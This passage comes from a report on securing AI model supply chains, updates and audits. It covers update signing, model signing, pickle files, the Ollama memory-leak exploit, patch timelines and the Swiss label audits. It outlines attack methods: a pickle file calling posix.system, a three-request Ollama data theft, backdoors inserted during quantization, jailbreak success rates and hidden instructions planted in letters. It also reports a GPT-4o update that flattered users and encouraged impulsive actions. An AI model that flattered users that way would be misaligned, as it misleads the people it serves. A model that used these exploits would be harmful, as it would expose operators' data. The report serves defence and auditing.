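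The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for software updaters that addresses both problems. It divides signing among several roles, each with its own keys. TUF's *Roles and metadata* lists four required roles.

| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | A list of the keys for every role, and how many must sign | An attacker adding their own keys |
| Targets | The names and hashes of the files users may install | Altered files |
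| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets lists | Combinations of old and new lists |
| Timestamp | A short statement of which snapshot is the latest | Old information passing as current |

An updater that already has the signed record for version 14 refuses the one for version 12. All of these signed records also have expiry dates. In a freeze attack, the old timestamp eventually expires and the attacker cannot sign a new one. If timestamps last one day, the updater reports an error within a day instead of wrongly treating version 14 as the latest. Expiry dates also help a newly installed updater, which has no stored version number to compare against.

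The drawback is that the supplier has to keep signing timestamps even when nothing has changed, and an outage in its signing system can stop everyone's updates. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post from Sigstore, a project that makes free signing tools, calls this regular signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. Regular signing is probably worth having for a model server that installs security fixes automatically.

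If the supplier wants customers to return to an old version, for example because a new model gives worse answers, it can release the old files again under a higher version number, with new signatures.

### Several keys instead of one

TUF also aims to limit the damage from stolen keys. A role can have several keys and accept a record only if enough of them have signed it. Suppose there are three keys, a thief steals each with probability *p* = 1% in a given year, and the thefts are independent. Under a rule that two of the three must sign, the attacker needs at least two keys. The probability of this is

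3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3 × 0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.000001 = 0.000298,

or about 0.03%. This is about 34 times safer than a single key with a 1% risk. The supplier can also lose one key and still sign updates. Requiring all three signatures would reduce the risk to one in a million, but losing any key would then stop updates until the supplier replaced it.

The calculation depends on the thefts being independent. If the supplier keeps all three keys on one server, and an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into it, the attacker gets all three at once, so the risk is 1%, the same as with a single key. Even a 0.2% chance that one break-in exposes all the keys raises the total risk to about 0.23%, nearly eight times the original figure, if the thefts are otherwise independent.

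Different people should therefore hold the keys, on different devices and preferably in different places. A key that is rarely needed, such as a root key, can stay offline. The timestamp key has to be available all the time, but it cannot be used on its own to approve a new file. LiteLLM's developers had instead used a single environment to store the credentials for PyPI and for two services that distribute Docker images.

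Criterion 9 of the Swiss label requires providers to protect the secrets that update checks rely on. It doesn't specify how many keys to use or where to keep them, so a provider with one well-guarded key could meet it. An auditor can still ask who could release an update alone and what an attacker would gain from breaking into the build server.

### Signing models

Ordinary signing tools can sign a file of weights, but a model usually consists of many files, and users may need only some of them. In June 2025, OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, published the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, which provides a common format for signing such models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists the hash of every file in the model, including configuration files, and signs the list.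 The signature is a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. Signers can use company certificates, their own keys, or Sigstore.

Sigstore avoids long-lived signing keys, and *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models. The training system proves its identity through an ordinary login service and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, a public record that Sigstore can add entries to but should not be able to remove them from unnoticed. The log entry lets users verify the signature after the certificate has expired.

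This method has no permanent private key for criterion 9 to protect. Instead, the identity used to obtain the certificate must be protected, so the login controls described earlier matter for updates too.

Verification also has to specify the expected signer, because anyone can sign a model as themselves. The sample command in IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide for users of its Granite models, includes both the expected email address and the expected login service. IBM calls the feature experimental.

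A rogue insider with access to the right identity can still obtain a valid company signature for a model, but the signature appears in the public log, where the company can find it if it monitors the log. Sigstore's claim that the log prevents such releases is therefore too strong. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) also points out that the log records who signed a file but not which registry distributed it.

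CoSAI's paper says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. That is true if users verify the signature, but the distributor can still offer an older model that the developer signed or, as Kliukovkin notes, substitute a different model signed by the same developer. The defence is to check the model's name and version as well as the signer, but Kliukovkin's proposal leaves open how to make sure the version is recent.

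Some large distributors have started signing models. NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it in its catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's model hub Kaggle that signs each model automatically when its author uploads it. This is convenient, but anyone who takes over an author's Kaggle account could upload a malicious model and get a valid signature for it.

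Counts of signed models are scarce and old. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%) on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. This figure does not show how many models are signed today, because the study predates OMS by two years and counted an older kind of signature, which covers changes to a repository. Those older signatures were also hard to check independently. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys at the time, so the researchers had to rely on its website to identify valid signatures.

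### Signed originals and converted copies

Many people who run models on their own machines use a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A third party often makes this copy. The copy's hash differs from that of the files the developer released, so the developer's signature does not cover it.

The person who made the copy can sign it, but the signature does not show that the conversion was faithful. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) notes that someone who inserts a backdoor during the conversion can sign the result just as validly. A stronger check would be to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes.

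Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None recorded all the information the researchers required for repeating the conversion. This was partly unavoidable because GGUF has no standard field for some of that information, such as compiler settings. The missing information does not mean that anyone had tampered with the models.

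The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. They reproduced one using only the information on the models' web pages. They reproduced seven on one common type of processor after adding a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact format of each part. The main obstacle is therefore missing records, which publishers could fix fairly easily. All four repositories came from one publisher, so the success rate may differ for other publishers.

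### Model files that run code

Some model files can run code on the computer that loads them. The best-known format with this problem is pickle, Python's general method for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include importing a function and calling it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a file that imports `posix.system`, a function that runs operating system commands, and calls it with a command chosen by the attacker. The command runs while the model is loading, so any signature check must happen before the file is loaded.

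Safetensors and GGUF are safer than pickle because they store data in a fixed layout and have no instructions for calling functions. They do not prevent every attack, since the program that reads them may have bugs. The Ollama flaw in the previous section involved a list of file hashes, not a pickle file.

Qin's team examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%), whose publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Users of these repositories do not necessarily load a pickle file, because publishers often keep one for old software after adding a safer version, according to *PickleBall* (2025). *PickleBall* also found that monthly downloads of models in pickle format were increasing. The 9.3% figure covers only recent, popular repositories,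 so it does not show whether use of the format has risen or fallen.

Most pickle files are harmless. Hugging Face's scanner had results for 8,859 of the files and labelled 21 "unsafe", and Qin's team counted all 21 as benign when it tested other scanners. False alarms are a serious problem for these tools because staff are likely to start ignoring alarms if harmless files often set them off. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models, or about a quarter.

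The team's scanner, DITTO, follows a model file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones and considers how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in the team's test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 benign ones. The team built both the scanner and the test set, so DITTO may do worse against attackers who have studied it.

Another option is a restricted loader, which permits only functions on an approved list. This is safer than scanning but can reject legitimate models. Qin and colleagues report that the PickleBall loader failed on 51 of 252 benign models. For an operator who can choose, the simplest rule is to refuse pickle files and ask for Safetensors or GGUF. CoSAI mentions a ban on pickle as an example of a company policy.

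### What a valid signature cannot show

A signature does not show that the signed content is harmless. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders inserted a backdoor into a SolarWinds network management product before the company signed it. Customers who checked the signature found it valid and installed the backdoor.

The problem is worse for models because nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code. A developer may unknowingly train a model on data that an attacker has planted, and then sign the model. CoSAI says that signing does not inherently guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can add a signed claim, such as a test score, but the signature shows only who made the claim, so someone still has to test the model.

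Signatures are useful after an incident, however. If a developer finds a backdoor in one version, operators with signed records can quickly check whether they installed that version.

### Hosted models and remote attestation

Someone who uses a chatbot in a browser has no file to hash and sees only the answers. Answers are a poor way to identify a model, because the same model can answer a question differently each time, and a change in the answers may come from a new system prompt rather than a new model. An application that calls a rented model also receives only answers, so the insurer cannot verify the weights if its supplier hosts them.

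Users therefore depend on what the operator tells them. Criterion 24 of the Swiss Digital Initiative's catalogue requires providers to make the software version easy to find and to include as much information about AI models as they can share publicly. EN 304 223 requires operators to tell users before updating a model. Neither rule gives users a way to check that the server runs the announced version.

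Remote attestation can provide some of this evidence. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or change. In a typical design, the user's program sends a random number to the server. The server's hardware computes a hash of the software in the protected area, then signs the hash and the random number with a key that the manufacturer built in. The user's program checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. The random number stops the server from replaying an old reply, much as the challenge does in a passkey login.

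Users need to know which hash to expect. If the developer publishes the code, outsiders can build it and compute the hash themselves. They can't do this for secret weights, but an auditor could test a model and publish its hash. Users could then confirm that the service still runs the version the auditor tested, which an ordinary certificate cannot show.

The evidence covers only what the hardware measures. If the measurement includes the server program but not the weights or the system prompt, the operator can change those without affecting the result. The user's connection must also end inside the protected area, or the operator could attest one model and send the user's questions to another. Connected tools usually run outside that area and need their own checks. Users must also trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such hardware.

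## How fast fixes arrive and how changed models are retested

A signature check protects an update on its way to the operator but doesn't make it arrive sooner. Attackers can keep exploiting a flaw until the operator installs the fix.

### Four intervals

The time a service stays exposed divides into four intervals, each largely in different hands.

| Interval | Begins when | Ends when | Who mostly controls it |
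|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A release introduces the flaw | Someone reports it to the developer | Researchers, attackers and the developer's own testers |
| Fix | The developer receives the report | A corrected version is available | The developer |
| Public notice | The corrected version is available | An advisory or CVE tells users about the flaw | The developer, the finder and the bodies that assign CVEs |
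| Installation | Users learn of the fix | The corrected version is running | The operator |

The intervals don't always come in this order. Attackers sometimes find a flaw first, and a finder who loses patience may publish before a fix exists. An operator who installs every new release automatically doesn't depend on public notice. For a hosted model, one company may control every step after discovery, so its customers have to wait for it to apply the fix.

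### The Ollama memory leak

CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in Ollama, has an unusually well-documented timeline. Cyera, the data security company that found the flaw, described the attack in *Bleeding Llama* (2026).

Ollama lets anyone who can reach its API upload a model file and convert it to another number format. The file includes a count of the numbers in each part of the model, and Ollama did not check this count against the actual data. An attacker could set the count to a million and supply only a few numbers. At two bytes per number, Ollama would then read about two megabytes, most of it from neighbouring memory. That memory could hold other users' questions, system prompts and environment variables, including API keys.

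Ollama wrote whatever it read into a new model file. The stolen text stayed readable because the attacker could choose a conversion from two-byte to four-byte numbers, which loses no information. A last request made Ollama upload the "model" to the attacker's server. The attack took three requests and required no login.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama | 0 |
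| 13 February | Cyera asks Ollama to acknowledge the report | 11 |
| 25 February | Ollama acknowledges it and shares a fix | 23 |
| 2 March | Cyera requests a CVE from MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE system | 28 |
| 26 April | Still without a result, Cyera turns to Echo, another body that can assign CVEs | 83 |
| 28 April | Echo assigns the number | 85 |
| 2 May | Cyera publishes its technical account | 89 |
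| 4 May | The official CVE record appears | 91 |

The fix therefore took 23 days, and the public identifier took another 68. The second figure uses the publication date of 4 May in MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) and in NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Cyera gives the date as 1 May, which would make it 65 days, but its timeline is not exact to the day, since it includes an entry for 29 February, which did not exist in 2026. *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) dates the release of the corrected version, 0.17.1, to 24 February, a day before Cyera says it saw the proposed fix.

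The lengths of the other two intervals are unknown. The CVE record lists every version before 0.17.1 as affected but does not identify the release that introduced the flaw, and nobody has published figures on how quickly Ollama's users updated.

The number of servers at risk is also uncertain. Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are exposed to the internet, but neither its technical account nor its separate advisory explains how it reached that figure, which includes servers whether or not they ran a vulnerable version. SentinelLABS counted about 175,000 exposed servers. The CVE record mentions only "large public-internet exposure".

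When the record appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation. But an owner who kept no logs may have trouble ruling out an attack, because the attack consists of requests that Ollama normally accepts. Updating doesn't recover anything already stolen, so Cyera advises owners of exposed servers to replace their keys and other secrets as well.

The wait for public notice was the longest interval that can be measured here, and its effect depends on how an operator decides when to update. An operator that installs every release within a week would be exposed for up to 30 days after Cyera's report (23 days until the release and 7 to install it). One that waits for a CVE and then takes 43 days to update would be exposed for 134 days (23 until the release, 68 more until the CVE, and 43 to update).

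### Why a fix can go unnoticed

Larger organisations run scanners that compare their installed software with a database of known vulnerabilities. Most of these scanners can't detect a flaw until it has a CVE. GitLab's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the entry for this flaw in GitLab's database for such scanners, is dated 4 May. For more than two months before then, a scanner that relied on CVEs would not have flagged a vulnerable copy of Ollama.

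Administrators would not have learned of the security fix from the release notes either. *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, an automated request to update Ollama in a US defence software repository, reproduces the notes for many versions. Those for 0.17.1 list support for a new model family, better memory use and several other changes, but no security fix. Cyera had warned Ollama on 26 February that users would not see the urgency of a security fix that was not labelled as one.

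Developers sometimes keep quiet about a flaw they have fixed because attackers could use an announcement to find it, and a short delay gives users time to update first. But users who don't know about the flaw have little reason to hurry, and in an open-source project anyone can compare the corrected code with the old code to see what changed.

AI has further weakened the case for quiet fixes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch, given only a rough idea of what it concerned. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that even a vague hint can be enough for an attacker. The operators who need a quiet fix may then be the people least likely to notice it.

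Two other Ollama flaws were made public before they were fixed. The Windows version downloaded and ran its own updates without checking their signatures, and a second flaw let an attacker choose where the downloaded file was saved. Together, the flaws let an attacker, such as someone on the same hotel Wi-Fi, plant a program that would run at every login. According to Hartmann, the security firm Striga reported both flaws on 27 January, and Poland's national response team made them public on 29 April. Ollama added a fix to its code on 11 May.

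For those 12 days, attackers could read a description of the flaws before users could get a corrected version. Users could protect themselves by turning off automatic downloads, but they would then have to install later security fixes themselves. The fix seems to have reached users in version 0.23.3, whose notes include the words "harden update flows" but do not describe the change as a security fix.

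### Disclosure policies and support periods

In a vulnerability disclosure policy, an organisation explains where outsiders can report a flaw and what will happen next. A useful policy also includes a promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. EN 304 223, ETSI's AI standard, requires developers and operators to publish a clear and accessible policy but doesn't specify its contents. ETSI's older standard for household devices requires the policy to include contact details and timelines for acknowledging reports and giving status updates. If Cyera had been promised an acknowledgement within, say, five working days, it could have cited that deadline when it had heard nothing after 11 days.

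Organisations that find vulnerabilities also have disclosure policies. Cyera's *vulnerability disclosure policy* gives a developer 90 calendar days to make a patch or other protection available, and if a patch arrives in time, Cyera waits another 30 days before publishing. Under these rules, Cyera could have published the memory leak from 27 March, but it waited until 2 May, apparently for a CVE identifier. Such deadlines put pressure on slow developers but do not bind the organisations that assign CVE identifiers.

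A support period is the time during which a developer promises to provide security fixes. ETSI's device standard requires manufacturers to publish one. EN 304 223 has no such rule and requires security updates only "where possible", with contingency plans for when the developer cannot provide them. This leaves an operator unsure how long a model or program will remain safe to use.

Which versions receive fixes also matters. The CVE record lists version 0.17.1 or later as the solution to the Ollama leak, so users had to accept that release's new features to get the fix. A developer that supports older versions can release a fix without new features, which is easier to test. For a hosted model, support normally ends when the developer switches the model off. Downloaded weights keep working as long as somebody has a copy, even after the developer stops fixing problems with them.

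### "Timely" or a fixed number of days

Criterion 7 of the Swiss label requires "timely" updates. How fast that should be depends partly on how soon attackers exploit new flaws, but measurements of this seem to contradict one another.

In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant estimates the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before a patch was available. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Yet *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found a median of 80 days from a CVE's publication to the first known exploitation.

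The two figures differ partly because they start from different events. A mean can also be negative even if most attacks came after a patch, because attackers may have exploited a minority of flaws long before one existed. Garrity's data, from the security company VulnCheck, show that the times vary widely. Of 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 23.43% on or before the day the CVE was published. Some of those flaws had already been public for a while, because a CVE sometimes follows an earlier advisory, as Garrity explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

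Other companies report even faster attacks. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that attackers exploited 91% of vulnerabilities with public attack code within 48 hours, in one case after 35 minutes. The 91% figure presumably covers only flaws that attackers eventually exploited. In Garrity's data, the number of newly exploited flaws was only 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in the same period.

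It is also unclear how much of this is getting worse. Garrity's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication was about 200, as in earlier periods. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation, whereas Garrity considers the effect real but modest so far.

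Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI systems, and attackers used 10 of them against VulnCheck's decoy servers. Some attackers broke into LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, and collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude.

Operators are slow by comparison. CyberScoop reports that a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations found that the median time to patch a vulnerability fully rose from 32 days to 43. Moody's, the credit rating company, found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for others (Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Moody's used data from February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so patching times may have changed since.

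These figures make a good case for fixed deadlines. Without one, a provider that takes 87 days can call its updates timely, and an auditor has no set limit to cite against it. But a single deadline would apply equally to a minor flaw in an internal tool and a leak on a public server. A rushed fix can also break the service, and some model weaknesses have no complete fix. ETSI's device standard leaves "timely" undefined for reasons like these, although it notes that developers conventionally finish handling a software vulnerability within 90 days.

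Setting patch deadlines by how dangerous each flaw is would probably be the best compromise. Garrity describes a CISA directive, BOD 26-04, that recommends patching within as little as three days when a flaw meets conditions such as known exploitation, easy automation or public exposure. An AI provider could write similar deadlines into its policy, and an auditor could check its update records against them.

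Any such limit has to specify when it starts. If operators had 30 days from the publication of a CVE, one who installed the Ollama fix on 3 June would have met the deadline even though the fix had been available for 98 days. A developer's deadline should run from the report of the vulnerability, and an operator's from the release of the fix. The operator's deadline is fair only if the developer labels security fixes clearly.

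### How a new model differs from a patch

The Ollama fix added a check on the size of the data. A developer can test such a patch by resending the malicious file and confirming that the program rejects it. Most other functions should behave as before.

A new version of a model replaces some or all of the weights, which can change any answer. The model may refuse requests it used to accept, choose a different tool, or follow a hidden instruction that the old version ignored. These changes can happen without a mistake in the code, which leaves no line for a programmer to correct, and the developer may not know which behaviours have changed.

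In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. In one part of the study, they asked 100 sensitive questions that the models should not answer directly, first plainly and then inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.

| Share of sensitive questions answered | March 2023 | June 2023 |
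|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became much harder to misuse, while GPT-3.5 became slightly more willing to answer the plain questions. The study is old and tested only one jailbreak, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. But it shows that an update can improve one security property and weaken another, and that two models from the same developer can change in different ways.

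After the same GPT-4 update, the share of the model's answers to programming problems that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the new version wrapped its code in formatting marks. The code inside was often fine, but software that ran the whole answer as code would have failed.

### What ETSI requires for updates

EN 304 223 covers model updates in more detail than the Swiss label does. In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so an organisation can claim to follow the standard without doing everything in this table.

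| Provision | Who | What | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4.1-1 | Developers and operators | Developers provide security updates where possible and notify operators, who deliver them to users | Shall |
| 5.3.1-2.2 | Operators | Tell users about security-relevant updates and explain them clearly | Shall |
| 5.2.3-4 | Operators | Tell users before updating a model | Shall |
| 5.2.3-3 | Developers and operators | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Shall |
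| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | Treat a major update as a new version, with new security tests | Should |
| 5.4.1-3 | Developers | Help operators assess changes, for example with preview access and versioned APIs | Should |
| 5.2.4-3 | Developers | Keep a log of changes to system prompts | Should |
| 5.4.2-4 | Developers and operators | Monitor for changes in behaviour that could affect security | Should |

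A versioned API lets a customer's application specify which model version to use, so the developer can release a new version without changing what existing customers receive.

The two recommendations about testing and logging overlap with requirements elsewhere in the standard, which makes them stronger than their wording suggests. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to security-test all models they release to operators or users. If an updated model counts as a released model, the developer must test it, even though 5.4.1-2 only recommends this. Similarly, 5.1.2-3 requires an audit trail of how developers manage prompts throughout each prompt's lifetime, which is hard to produce without recording changes.

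The standard does not define a "major" update, set a notice period for users, or give customers a right to keep the old version temporarily. An operator could announce a new model one minute before switching to it and still satisfy the wording of 5.2.3-4.

### A retest, step by step

Suppose the insurance company's supplier offers a new model for the claims assistant. The company could test it like this:

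1. Keep a fixed set of test cases. It might include 500 claims letters with hidden instructions, a few hundred requests for files the handler may not see, and a large number of ordinary requests that the assistant ought to complete.
2. Write down the allowed decline before seeing any results. For example, the new model may follow hidden instructions in at most one percentage point more of the letters, and it must never delete a file without confirmation.
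3. Run the old and new models on the same cases, with the same system prompt, tools and filters. Repeat each case, since answers vary, and keep every result.
4. Examine the cases in which the two models differ, as well as the totals.
5. If the new model passes, give it to a small share of users and increase the share in stages.
6. Keep the old model, prompts and tool definitions together, so that staff can restore the complete old version.

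Suppose the old model follows the hidden instructions in 10 of the 500 letters and the new one in 20. The failure rate has risen from 2% to 4%, more than the company allowed. To see whether this could be chance, the testers look at the letters on which the models differ. Say that both models failed on 6 letters, only the old one on 4, and only the new one on 14. If the models were equally good, each of the 18 differing letters would be as likely to go against one as the other. The probability that at least 14 of them would go against the new model is

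(3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) / 2^18 = 4,048 / 262,144, or about 1.5%.

The decline is therefore probably real, and the company should not install the model without further protection.

A small test can easily miss a problem. If a model passes all *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model with a perfect score on 100 letters could still have a failure rate of nearly 3%, and real attackers will choose the letters that work. The company also has to add new attacks to its test set as they appear and run them on both models. Otherwise it will measure resistance to older attacks, which the developer may have trained the new model to recognise.

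Staged release catches some of what the tests miss, but early stages can miss rare errors because they handle few requests. Suppose the service handles 100,000 requests a day and the new model makes a serious error once in 10,000 requests. If 1% of requests go to the new model, the chance of at least one such error in a day is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. At 10% of requests it is about 63%, and someone still has to notice the error. Each stage should therefore last long enough to handle a useful number of requests, and staff should check samples of the answers.

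### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The fault was in the model's behaviour rather than its security, but security changes go through the same kind of release process.

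According to the account OpenAI published that May, the update had passed the usual checks. It did well in offline tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test in its release process that measured this kind of flattery. It released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

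One cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought this had weakened another signal that had limited flattery. The trial with users could not easily expose the problem, since people who enjoy flattery tend to rate it well. A security test can fail in the same way if the company measures only satisfaction, because users may prefer an assistant that asks for fewer confirmations.

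The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the effect quickly, and the next day began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. This was much faster than the Ollama fix could spread, because OpenAI controlled every copy of the model. That control had also let it change the model for all its users without telling them first, which it did because it expected the update to be subtle. ETSI's provision on telling users before a model update would now forbid this.

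OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems as a reason to stop a release, even when other measurements look good. This policy would have helped here only if someone had given enough weight to the testers' unease. A fixed test set covers only the problems its designers thought of, so a company also needs a way for people to delay a release when they see something the tests don't measure.

### Pinned versions and retirement

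Operators can avoid sudden changes by pinning a model, which means telling the API to use one particular version until they choose another. This gives them time to retest and keeps their earlier test results relevant. But even with the same weights, the service can behave differently if the developer changes the filters around the model or a connected tool sends a new description.

A pinned model also keeps its weaknesses. In the 2023 comparison, customers had to choose between the March version of GPT-4, whose code more often ran without editing, and the later version, which was better at resisting the jailbreak. Under the jailbreak, the March version answered 78% of the sensitive questions and the later version answered 31%.

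Developers therefore need to be able to retire old versions. Retiring them also saves money, because every old model kept available uses expensive hardware, so customers may reasonably suspect that a retirement described as a security measure is partly about cost. A developer can address this suspicion by publishing the retirement date when it releases a model, and by offering the old and new versions side by side long enough for customers to complete a retest. A few months would be enough for many operators, though an insurer or hospital may need longer.

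Serious flaws call for an exception to planned retirement dates. If an attacker can reliably make an old model leak customers' files, the developer may be able to protect it for a short time with a new filter or fewer tool permissions. Otherwise, the developer should withdraw it quickly and explain why. Operators can prepare by keeping a second tested version ready, or at least by knowing how to switch off the affected tools while staff continue the work by hand.

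None of this works for weights that people have downloaded. The developer can publish a warning and stop distributing the old version, but it cannot withdraw existing copies. Each operator has to decide when to retire its copy, and needs a current list of the models it uses to know whether a warning applies.

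## How an auditor tests the controls

An auditor has to find out whether a provider's controls exist and work, usually in limited time and mostly from evidence supplied by the provider's own staff. The Swiss Digital Trust Label is a useful example because the foundation that created it published a lot about how its audits ran.

### From application to award

A provider applies for the label for a single service. Cisco's label, for example, covers its meeting service Webex and not the rest of the company. According to SGS's *Digital Trust Label Certification*, SGS quotes a fixed price based on the service's complexity, then audits the service against the criteria. A panel of experts reviews the findings. A service must meet every criterion to receive the label, which lasts three years. A strong result in one area therefore cannot make up for a weak one elsewhere, an issue people had asked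 about in the 2021 consultation.

The foundation sought an audit firm in *Request for Proposal Audit Services* (Kaliff, 2023). It asked for auditors with at least three years' experience of ISO certifications and a qualification such as lead auditor for ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security. The auditors would use existing templates and do most audits online. Kaliff estimated the effort at "8-15 FTEs" spread over three to six months. FTE normally means a full-time employee, but here it presumably means a working day. If so, an auditor had roughly two to three and a half hours for each of the 35 criteria, including writing the report. That is enough time to read a password policy and try out a login page, but not to review the source code of a large service by hand.

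Providers also have to prepare. After two trial audits, Gädig (2021), in *Progress Update on the Digital Trust Label*, reported that the label required in-depth documentation and procedures. Some services failed the audit, according to ThePrint's *How to trust a digital company with personal data?*

### Who decides

At first, SGS wrote a report with a recommendation. To remain independent, the Swiss Digital Initiative reviewed the report and made the final decision on awarding the label. A committee of outside experts also read each report and gave its own recommendation. In 2022 the committee had three members, two of them from the same consulting firm. The provider paid SGS directly. This is common in certification, but it gives an auditor a reason to keep clients happy, so it helped that SGS didn't make the final decision.

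Since January 2025, SGS has owned the label as well as auditing for it. SGS still refers to an expert panel, but it does not explain on its page who appoints the members or whether any come from outside the company. SGS employees who did not work on an audit could still catch mistakes in it, but they would be less independent than a foundation that earned nothing from audits. The award process had drawn criticism even before the handover. In a debate at the University of Zurich, André Golliez of the Swiss Data Alliance pointed to a possible lack of transparency in how companies get the label, according to Digital Society Initiative's *What are the benefits of the “Digital Trust Label”?*

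SGS was still offering the label in August 2026, but it does not appear to have announced any awards since the handover. It is also unclear which version of the criteria SGS uses. Its page refers to 35 criteria, but auditors must use the current catalogue, which has 43. The page may be out of date, since SGS mentioned the 2024 update when it took over the label. The version matters a great deal for the newer AI criteria but not for passwords, secrets and updates, because criteria 4 to 10 did not change. An applicant should ask SGS which version it uses before signing a contract.

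Other auditors avoid this problem by naming the exact documents they used. FOITT's *Audit Attestation 284/2026* (2026), which concerns the digital certificates that the Swiss government's IT office issues, lists the version number and date of each standard and of the office's own policy (version 3.5.2 of 6 June 2025).

The label's catalogue contains no test procedures. It requires auditors to use two companion documents, the Interpretation Guidelines and the Code of Practice, so an audit's strictness depends on those documents and on the auditor's judgement.

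### Kinds of evidence

An auditor can read documents, interview staff, inspect settings and test the running service.

| Evidence | Example | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | A password policy | What the provider intends | Whether anyone follows the policy |
| Interviews | Asking an engineer how to replace a leaked key | Whether staff know the procedure | Anything staff have forgotten, never knew or prefer to hide |
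| Inspection of settings | Reading the attempt limit in the login system | How the system is configured that day | A second login route with different settings, or a bug that makes the setting ineffective |
| Live tests | Entering wrong passwords until the account locks | What the system does | Anything the auditor did not try |

Many audits rely mainly on documents and interviews. In one published examination for the Swiss Federal Chancellery, examiners used both to check 21 requirements for how Swiss Post develops its e-voting software. They found one minor problem (a missing document) and two opportunities for improvement. These methods suit questions about how a team works, but they would not reveal whether a server accepts an altered update.

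Auditors who follow the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, also inspect configurations and samples of real work. They check how an AI application receives its secrets, whether the release process signs container images, and whether the API authenticates its users and limits their requests. They ask for recent examples of staged releases and the results of rollback tests.

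ETSI's *CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2021), the companion specification for household devices, sets out basic tests that exclude sophisticated attacks and invasive analysis of hardware and software. TS 104 216, the equivalent document for ETSI's AI standard, was still in development in January 2026, according to WiredGov. Until auditors have such a document, they need to write many of their own tests for AI services.

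### Testing three requirements

The following example plans show how an auditor could test three of the label's requirements. They are not SGS's own procedures. Live tests can lock accounts or interrupt a service, so the auditor and the provider should agree beforehand on which accounts to use, when to run the tests and who can stop them.

#### Attempt limits on login

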